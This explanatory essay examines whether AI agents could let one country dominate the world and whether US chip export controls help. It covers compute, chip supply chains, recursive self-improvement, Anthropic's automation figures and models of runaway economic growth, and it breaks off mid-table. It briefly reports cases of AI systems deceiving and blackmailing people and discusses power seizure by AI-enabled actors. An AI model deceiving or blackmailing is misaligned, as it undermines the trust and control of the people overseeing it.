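# Could AI let one country dominate the world, and do export controls on advanced chips help prevent it?

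## What would it mean for one country to dominate through AI, and why do chips matter?

Governments, above all those of the United States and China, now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power. Some researchers, officials and AI executives argue that a country with millions of highly capable AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision) could gain an economic and military lead that no rival could reverse. Others expect rivals to copy the technology, or expect power to go to whichever country uses it best. The policy that people most often draw from the first view is to limit rivals' access to advanced AI chips, the processors built for the calculations in AI models. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since 2022.

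### Leading, being strongest, and dominating

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the extreme case its standard name, a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom had in mind an advantage held by a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. He thought it could use the advantage to form a singleton, a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. In the debate about countries, the holder is instead a government that commands such systems, which adds the assumption that the government stays in control of them.

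How much of an advantage a country needs to dominate depends on its opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant party may need to be safe from every existing or future attack. A state that could wreck its rival but would suffer the same in return does not dominate it.

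People who speak of "winning" the AI race can mean quite different outcomes. A country leads in AI if it has the best models, or the most computing power to run them. The United States leads on both counts today, and other states still defy it. A country is the strongest power if its economy and armed forces outweigh those of any other, which helps it in most disputes but leaves others able to refuse its demands at a price they may accept. Only a country that could impose its will on everyone else, even on a coalition of all the others, would hold a decisive strategic advantage. (The think tank RAND uses a narrower term, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance.)

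The years after 1945 show how far apart the last two outcomes can be. The United States had the largest economy in the world and, until 1949, the only atomic bombs. Yet Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that a postwar plan would have secured American predominance for a generation, but it collapsed once Stalin saw that the West could outvote him, and the Cold War followed. It is hard to settle whether the United States lacked a decisive advantage or only declined to use one. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a large part of its territory and army.

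Bostrom argues that many of the things that keep people from exploiting such an advantage, such as their reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, would not restrain an artificial system. That part of his argument applies poorly to countries as long as people still make the decisions there. A country could therefore be able to dominate but unwilling to try.

### What compute is for

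Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Developers need compute at three points in a model's life.

Training is the best-known use of AI chips. The developer runs a huge quantity of data through the model and adjusts its parameters until it performs well. Before that final run, the developer also uses chips for experiments, which include trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing ideas that mostly fail, and building whole models that the company never releases. The finished model then needs chips every time someone uses it, a process engineers call inference. An AI agent is a running copy of a model, and it occupies a share of some chips for as long as it works.

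AI developers spend far more on experiments than on the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on final training runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Three companies are a small sample, but the pattern held across two countries and budgets that differed more than twentyfold.

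Inference is taking up a growing share of OpenAI's computing capacity. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks compute, estimates that this capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. Research and development used more of it than inference did in 2024, but the split was roughly even in 2025.

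A rival can reduce its need for chips more in some of these three uses than in others. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the experimentation. It may also need less compute for training if it uses the outputs of a better model. But it still needs chips to run the model it ends up with. If two countries had the same model and equally efficient hardware, but one had seven times the compute, that country could run about seven times as many agents or give each one far more compute for reasoning. The argument about domination therefore depends more on a country's total compute than on who has the best model in a given month.

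RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. It argued that the real American advantage was owning far more chips, and better ones.

A country also needs a steady supply of new chips to maintain its share of the world's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, quarterly sales would be sixteen times as large as at the start, and the share of a country that received no new chips would shrink to very little, even if it kept all the chips it had.

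### How an AI chip comes into being

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) separates the inputs into logic (the processor itself), memory, and the advanced packaging that joins them. Each has its own suppliers and bottlenecks.

**Design** is mostly American. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has a small but growing share. It was not held back by a lack of design skill. Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, says Huawei released a 7-nanometre AI chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia did. A Taiwanese factory made the chip, and in 2020 the US government cut Huawei off from that factory.

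**Lithography** uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, reportedly ordered one in April 2018, but export controls stopped the purchase.

**Fabrication** turns the printed wafers into working processors. Taiwan holds this step through TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes most of the chips in American data centres. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. SMIC, without EUV machines, has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years, in Allen's account. (The number names a generation of the process, and smaller means denser and more efficient.)

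**High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** is stacked memory placed beside the processor. Without it, the chip cannot receive data fast enough. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung lead production, and the American firm Micron is the third large producer. Chinese production is at an early stage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026.

**Packaging**, which joins processor and memory into one unit, brings the supply chain back to Taiwan. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged there, which allowed Epoch AI to trace them through customs records, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

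**Data centres** house the finished chips, and the United States has the most, 5,427 by Stanford HAI's count. For AI, size is a better comparison than the number of buildings. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China is ahead in power, generating twice as much electricity as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*.

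The United States can therefore block China's access only with help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, or by putting pressure on them. China also has leverage, since it dominates the supply of critical minerals that Nvidia relies on. Policymakers still find chips attractive to control because they are physical goods made in a handful of factories, and the leading models sell for $25,000 to $60,000 each, according to Allen. A government has a much better chance of counting and stopping such goods than of stopping an idea.

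### Imitation and adoption

Writers on technology use "diffusion" for two processes that affect power differently. Imitation is the spread of a technology from the leading country to its rivals, by copying, buying, hiring or stealing. When it happens fast, the leader's head start shrinks. Adoption is the spread of a technology through one country's firms, public bodies and armed forces, and its speed determines how much that country gets out of the technology, whoever invented it.

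A country can build leading AI models without using AI widely. The United States builds the leading models, yet it ranked twenty-fourth by the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, according to a Microsoft study cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were near the top. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. If he is right, comparing the two countries' best models misses much of what China is trying to do.

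Chips also matter for adoption, because widespread use of AI requires a lot of inference. Allen quotes a vice-president of the cloud unit of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, who in May 2025 called the shortage of computing resources "the most severe problem". The vice-president expected tighter American controls to widen China's gap with the United States in the short term.

### Where the two countries stand

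The American lead in AI compute is large, but its size depends on whether one counts computing power or chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何. China's share by number of chips was about 18%, but many of its chips were weaker models.

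Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign compute alone makes up about a fifth of China's supply.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also gives a ratio of sixteen to one for AI computing power in general, but ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, reporting on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives that ratio for training compute only. For all uses together, a ratio closer to seven to one fits the customs data.

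The gap in model quality is much narrower. The best Chinese systems score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to both 80,000 Hours and the Institute for Progress, so RAND's forecast of parity within 2025 was somewhat early. The short lag is hard to explain if chips alone determine who leads, since a sixteenfold advantage in training compute has produced a lead of about half a year. One reply is that imitation hides the effect of compute on model quality, and that the effect will show in the number of agents each country can run.

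By at least one count, China has more of the world's top AI researchers than the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37% work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. More than half of the top group took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours.

Manufacturing favours China as well. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match Chinese scale without a coalition. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites figures from the insurer Allianz Trade showing that China had the largest share of world exports of AI-related goods in 2025, at 18%, against 12% for Taiwan. Exports are only a rough guide to production because they leave out goods a country makes and uses itself.

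### From powerful agents to restricted chips

The case for chip controls as a guard against domination is a chain of claims, and each can fail separately.

| Claim | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| With enough compute, a country could run so many capable agents that its lead in AI would feed on itself. | How could a large number of AI agents give one country a lead that keeps growing? |
| That lead would become an economic lead too large to reverse. | Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world economically? |
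| Or it would become a military lead that rivals could not deter. | Could AI make one country militarily unbeatable? |
| Rivals could not copy the technology in time. | How quickly can rivals copy frontier AI? |
| The country that invents AI would also gain the most from using it. | Does power go to the country that invents AI or the one that uses it best? |
| Chips are the best point at which to hold a rival back, and doing so is worth the cost and the risk. | What is the case for restricting chips, and what are the main objections? |
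| The rules cover the chips and machines that matter. | What do the US export rules restrict, and how have they changed? |
| Chinese firms cannot get round the rules on a large scale. | How do Chinese firms still get American computing power? |
| China cannot soon replace what it loses with chips of its own. | Can China make its own advanced chips, and did the controls speed this up? |
| With less compute, Chinese AI advances more slowly. | Have the controls slowed Chinese AI? |

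The argument requires only one of the economic and military claims to be true, but both would be weaker if other countries could quickly copy the leader's advances. A government could also support the controls without believing that any country could dominate the world. It might only want to keep a rival's armed forces a year or two behind. That goal does not depend on runaway growth or an irreversible lead, but it still depends on the controls working.

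## How could a large number of AI agents give one country a lead that keeps growing?

The best-known version of this argument involves a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, introduced in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay describes an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, uses a computer as a remote employee would, and works on its own on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The chips that trained the model could then run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or in teams.

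Two later essays by Amodei apply the idea to power between states. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military controlled these geniuses and the others had nothing equivalent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he raises the number to 100 million and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence work. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He uses both population figures as illustrations and does not derive them.

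Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more detailed case in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that AI could transform the world without first automating the whole economy. Automating AI research would be enough, because AI researchers do nearly all of their work on computers. Aschenbrenner thought that millions of automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and that superintelligence would follow. Another essay in the series, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

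The two men differ in detail, but their argument needs the same six premises:

1. AI systems will soon do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as the best people.
2. A country with enough chips can run millions of these systems at once.
3. The systems will improve AI itself, and each improvement will speed up the search for the next.
4. The country where this begins first will pull further ahead, because its rivals will have no comparable agents.
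5. Its agents will also speed up research in other fields, and the results will reach its economy and armed forces before rivals can respond.
6. Its government will control the agents and what they produce.

Nobody can yet confirm the first premise, and the expected date has moved later. In 2024 Amodei thought AI of this kind could arrive as early as 2026. In June 2026 he still placed it a year or two away, if the trend continued. Aschenbrenner thought AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. Amodei has a commercial interest in the debate, since he sells the technology he describes and favours restrictions that would hold back his Chinese competitors. This is a reason to check his premises, but it doesn't show that any of them is false.

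### Why agents differ from earlier technologies

Once a developer has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. A country that bought more looms or computers still needed people to run them, and people take about twenty years to raise and educate. Aschenbrenner notes that hiring and training 100 million new researchers would be very difficult, whereas a laboratory could teach one automated researcher how the lab works and then copy it. The copies would work day and night, and could share what they learn far more completely than human colleagues can.

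The most important difference is that agents may be able to do the research that improves them. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but the number and skill of the engineers has limited the pace. If agents could replace the engineers, the research workforce would grow with the supply of chips and every gain in efficiency.

### From chips to agents

Three quantities determine how many agents a country can run. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The calculation is:

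*number of agents = chips × tokens each chip produces per second ÷ tokens each agent uses per second*

Suppose a country has one million chips and each produces 1,000 tokens a second, for a total of a billion tokens a second. If an agent uses 50 tokens a second, the country can run 20 million agents. With half the chips, it can run 10 million. A million chips is realistic even for one large developer, judging by OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. A country with fewer chips could compensate, since doubling the output of each chip or halving the tokens each agent needs would double the number of agents.

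Aschenbrenner used prices to estimate that AI could do the work of 100 million researchers. He assumed that a leading developer would soon have tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, an older model that cost about $1 an hour to rent. At the prices OpenAI then charged for GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips could together produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing the chips' hourly output by a person's gives nearly 200 million human equivalents. He set aside half of the chips for experiments, which leaves about 100 million.

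The result depends heavily on what counts as a worker. Aschenbrenner's measure equates a human researcher with 100 tokens a minute, which is less than two a second, while the agent in the example above uses 50 a second. By his measure, the same billion tokens a second would equal 600 million human researchers instead of 20 million agents. Neither conversion measures how much useful work the tokens produce. An agent may spend thousands of tokens on something a person sees at a glance, but it may also finish in minutes what takes a person a week. Absolute figures such as 50 million or 100 million are therefore very uncertain. The ratio between two countries is much more reliable, because the uncertain quantities cancel out if their models and chips are similar.

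Amodei's imagined country of 50 million would be more than 1,600 times as large as the largest deployment that a developer has described in these terms. In September 2026, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August. At the rates in the example, 1,500 chips could run them all.

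The comparison is rough. Anthropic's count covers only its most-used internal platform and leaves out the agents its customers run, and a frontier model may produce far fewer tokens per chip than in the example. Even so, the chips needed to run the agents are probably not the only limit on their number. Agents that do research also start experiments, which need their own chips, and people still have to direct much of the work and check the results.

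### When research feeds on itself

In the AI research feedback loop, agents would find a more efficient algorithm, which would let the same chips run more agents or more capable ones. These agents would find the next improvement sooner, and the cycle would repeat. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work, which would slow the loop.

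According to Aschenbrenner, the loop sustains itself if, after a tenfold gain in efficiency, the next tenfold gain takes less than ten times as much work, but not if it takes more.

Progress speeds up if each tenfold gain takes less than ten times as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Suppose the first gain takes a year and lets the same chips run ten times as many agents to work on the next. If each gain takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes less than four months and the third about one month. If each takes twenty times as much work, the second takes two years and the third takes four. At exactly ten times, every gain takes a year. Taken literally, the three-times case would produce unlimited progress within a year and a half, which is impossible. Aschenbrenner accepts that a ceiling exists but doubts that AI would reach it within the next five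 tenfold gains.

He believes the condition holds, and his evidence is a rough estimate he calls "napkin math". Algorithms had been improving about a hundredfold every four years, while the number of researchers working on them at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold, so a hundredfold gain had required much less than a hundredfold increase in effort. He adds that the researchers Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman had reached similar conclusions with a growth model, and that Epoch AI's work on the data suggested the same.

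The estimate may overstate what adding researchers alone would achieve. The laboratories' computing power for experiments also grew in those years, and some of the progress may have come from running more experiments.

Aschenbrenner regards limited compute for experiments as the most important obstacle. He argues that a million times as many researchers would make progress about ten times faster, not a million times. He writes that automated researchers could test ideas at small scale and predict more accurately which experiments were worth running. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding trivial bugs and low-value experiments would save between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the compute on most projects. Above all, more efficient algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that is right, the number of experiments the agents can run would grow along with the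 number of agents. But most of the extra agents would be waiting for chips if the decisive tests require very large training runs.

Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury offered a counterexample. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading laboratories produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on other topics until recently and do not know what the laboratories know. Both explanations are plausible, and we cannot tell from this example which is right, so it gives little support to either side on how far extra researchers could get without extra chips.

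Partial automation also limits how much agents can speed up research. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. Aschenbrenner expected something like this in the early stages, with research going 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least three times as fast a year later, and ten times as fast by 2028 or 2029.

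Diminishing returns might stop the feedback loop after one large burst of progress, but that burst could still put one country far ahead if its rivals had nothing similar.

### How far has the loop got?

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's reports about itself. The newest figures are from its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which it works fully autonomously.

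Anthropic built the index from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators. Even an accurate index would only record who does the work. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its research to agents and still improve its models no faster, if the remaining work limited its speed.

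Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research employees in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

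METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, urges caution about such surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites previous research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff. The review also supports the other side of the debate, because METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

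Claude gets its strongest results on tasks where people have set the goal in advance. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another project, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each answer by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly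 to full-sized models.

The evidence on Claude's judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen badly, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Because the sample included only bad human choices, and another copy of Claude judged the answers, the test is better evidence of progress between models than of Claude having better judgement than researchers.

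Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can check it, and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, and that shortages of chips or energy could slow the trend.

The length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. This acceleration could be a sign that AI is already speeding up AI research, but developers also spent much more on compute over the same period, which could explain it just as well.

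The loop depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which none of these figures measures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research, and warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. The 2026 evidence makes a good case that AI speeds up parts of AI research, but it does not yet show that the loop can sustain itself.

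### From more research to more power

A working loop can widen the gap in capability without lengthening the leader's head start. Suppose that two countries follow the same path, one six and a half months behind the other, which is about the present gap between the best American and Chinese models. If the leader's progress becomes ten times faster, it covers in those months what would previously have taken more than five years. The follower still reaches the same point six and a half months later, but until then it faces a far more capable opponent. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if the loop runs quickly.

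Amodei describes a stronger possibility, a "runaway advantage" in which the leader keeps extending its lead. For its head start to lengthen, the leader must improve faster at a given stage than the follower does when it reaches that stage. The most obvious reason it might do so is that it has more chips, which is part of Amodei's case for denying chips to China.

A lead in chips could produce a smaller lead in research speed. Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times as many researchers would make progress ten times faster. The present American lead in compute would allow roughly seven times as many agents, which would speed up research by only about 40% if the same relationship held for smaller increases. The leader could also run more experiments, which might add much more, but a follower that copied the results could cancel some of the gain.

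A country must then turn new knowledge into something it can use. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because agents would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its crews, whereas a country whose agents have designed weapons decades ahead of today's gains little until its factories can build them.

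In his 2024 framework, Amodei compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, who are of little use without planes. He lists several things that can hold back even a country of geniuses: the speed of physical processes, missing data, problems too complex to predict, laws and habits, and the limits of physics. Ten million agents working on drone manufacture could improve the designs and software, but the number of drones would still depend on motors, batteries and factories.

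Both men reply that agents could operate existing robots and design better ones. Aschenbrenner expects robotics to delay the process by a few years at most. But the follower is currently only months behind. If it can build comparable agents while the leader is still building factories, much of the leader's advantage may disappear before it adds to military power. The leader would gain most quickly in work that produces information, such as hacking, intelligence analysis and software.

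The research organisation Forethought expects the scale of AI labour to overcome these delays. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cognitive labour AI models supply is growing more than twentyfold a year. Even at half the present rate of improvement, the paper argues, that labour could contribute more to technological progress than all human researchers do, and then grow another millionfold within a decade. Forethought believes this would bring a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. The growth estimate covers only cognitive labour, and the technologies that labour would produce are still a forecast. Forethought also urges governments to remove the bureaucracy that makes it hard for them to use advanced AI, which suggests that new inventions would not automatically increase a state's power.

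To gain national power from AI agents, a government must also be able to direct them, and at present private companies own most of them. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse such power. He also warns that a state which merely hosts large data centres could seize them and run the AI for its own purposes, although it could not advance the technology that way. The agents may also be unreliable. Amodei cites ample evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, including cases of deception and blackmail. A government that could not trust its agents would have to check their work at human speed, losing much of the advantage of having millions of them.

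## Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world economically?

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, if its economy became so large that all the others together no longer mattered. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

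### How a steady lead becomes a widening gap

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. As long as they all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects AGI to end this pattern once it can do physical as well as intellectual work. A country could then turn output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and the extra labour would produce more output to invest. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew. He represents this with a hyperbolic formula:

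*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)*

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.02 and two countries that start at 1 and 0.7, the formula gives:

| Year | Leader's output (growth rate) | Follower's output (growth rate) | Ratio |
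|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 0.7 (1.4%) | 1.4 |
| 40 | 5 (10%) | 1.6 (3.2%) | 3.1 |
| 49 | 50 (100%) | 2.2 (4.5%) | 22 |

The formula makes the leader's output infinite at year 50, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth. But the leader's advantage grows well before then. The follower reaches the leader's starting size after about 21 years and stays about 21 years behind on the same path, and that lag represents more and more growth as the leader speeds up.

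Davidson's example starts with a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large as the follower. He thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything, and he finds it plausible that computing power and factories could eventually double in weeks.

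### Why a country would need more than half of world output

The formula treats each country as if it grew alone. Countries that trade with each other share many of the inputs to growth, so Davidson argues that the formula applies better to trading blocs than to individual countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, the formula implies that they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

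The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. A single country could also pass half if AI multiplied its output relative to the rest of the world by eight, which is Davidson's figure for the rise in Britain's share during industrialisation. Davidson calculates in his footnotes that the American economy, now a third the size of the rest of the world's, would then make up just over 70% of the total. China's economy, now a quarter the size of the rest of the world's, would make up two-thirds.

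Britain is a weak precedent for one country outgrowing the rest of the world. According to a footnote in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, its share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to only 8% in 1900, and more than two centuries of that period came before the Industrial Revolution.

Davidson also doesn't expect the United States to raise its share of the world economy above half by bargaining. If it refused to trade with a bloc three times its size, its share would shrink towards zero, so it would have little leverage to demand most of the gains from a deal.

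A country with more than half of world output would still depend on others for essential goods. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover ASML's know-how before it could replace the company's lithography machines. Davidson replies that even if a complete break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to get a favourable deal.

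This reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output, then loses its lithography machines and falls to a fifth of its previous output, while everyone else falls to a third of theirs. The leader's share drops to about 47%. The outcome depends on who controls the inputs that are hardest to replace.

### Copying, and the location of the factories

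The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that countries that are behind can copy the leader's discoveries instead of making their own. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States while catching up. Apart from the question of how quickly rivals can copy frontier AI, Davidson also gives an economic reason to expect new technology to spread.

A country with abundant AI labour would want to combine it with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. For example, American AI systems might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots would build the next generation there. American companies would compete to sell such services because the profits would be very large. This competition might let the German firms keep most of the gains, and the German government could tax the production. For the United States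 to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many of these sales, which would make the country poorer in the short term.

Davidson thinks an alliance might try to outgrow authoritarian rivals economically, and he regards the export controls on AI chips as a first step. He also considers a scenario in which a small group seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI systems to control the economy. If neither happens, he expects competition between American companies to spread the technology.

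A commenter who helped write AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, thought this too cautious. Discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong, the commenter argued that even Israel could outgrow everyone else if it were six months ahead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade, but conceded that the lead would not last if the United States had more than ten times Israel's compute. Davidson agreed that a country could outgrow the rest if it gained more than half of the world's useful physical capital before the others had comparable AI, but he was less sure that factories and robots could double every three months so early. He added that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead.

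Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A single company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake everyone else. He initially thought growth that fast was unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI. He later called it more plausible if AI systems first improved themselves far beyond AGI.

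Davidson's last objection is that the winners would set a precedent that could be used against some of them. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody starts. Davidson answers that the members might accept the risk, share an ideology that no smaller faction would have, or use AI to make binding commitments. He also answers that if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop a faction from breaking away. This is one of the two answers he finds most persuasive, but it does not apply to an alliance, and only an alliance already has more than half of world output.

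### Resources in space

Even a very large lead in technology might not last. Once the leader reached the limits of what technology can do, its growth would slow and other countries would catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so controlling the solar system would matter far more than controlling any territory on Earth.

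This argument better explains how dominance could last than how it could arise. If countries claim the solar system's resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of them, and its share does not change. Its share would grow only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

### RAND's model of two blocs

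To find out when a lead feeds on itself and when it fades, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model with a leader and a follower. He measures every gap between them in natural logarithms: 0 means that they are equal, 0.69 that the leader is twice as far along, and 4.6 that it is a hundred times as far. The gap in income per person is:

*Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)*

Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital per person, Δx the gap in the quality of technology, and Δz the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each bloc adds to its human labour. Sytsma sets α, the share of income that goes to capital, at 0.3. If the leader's technology is twice as good and nothing else differs, its income is about 1.6 times as high at first, and twice as high once investors have responded by building more capital there.

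Three further equations give the change in each gap per year, with Δh for the gap in AI hardware:

*change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)*

*change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)*

*change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
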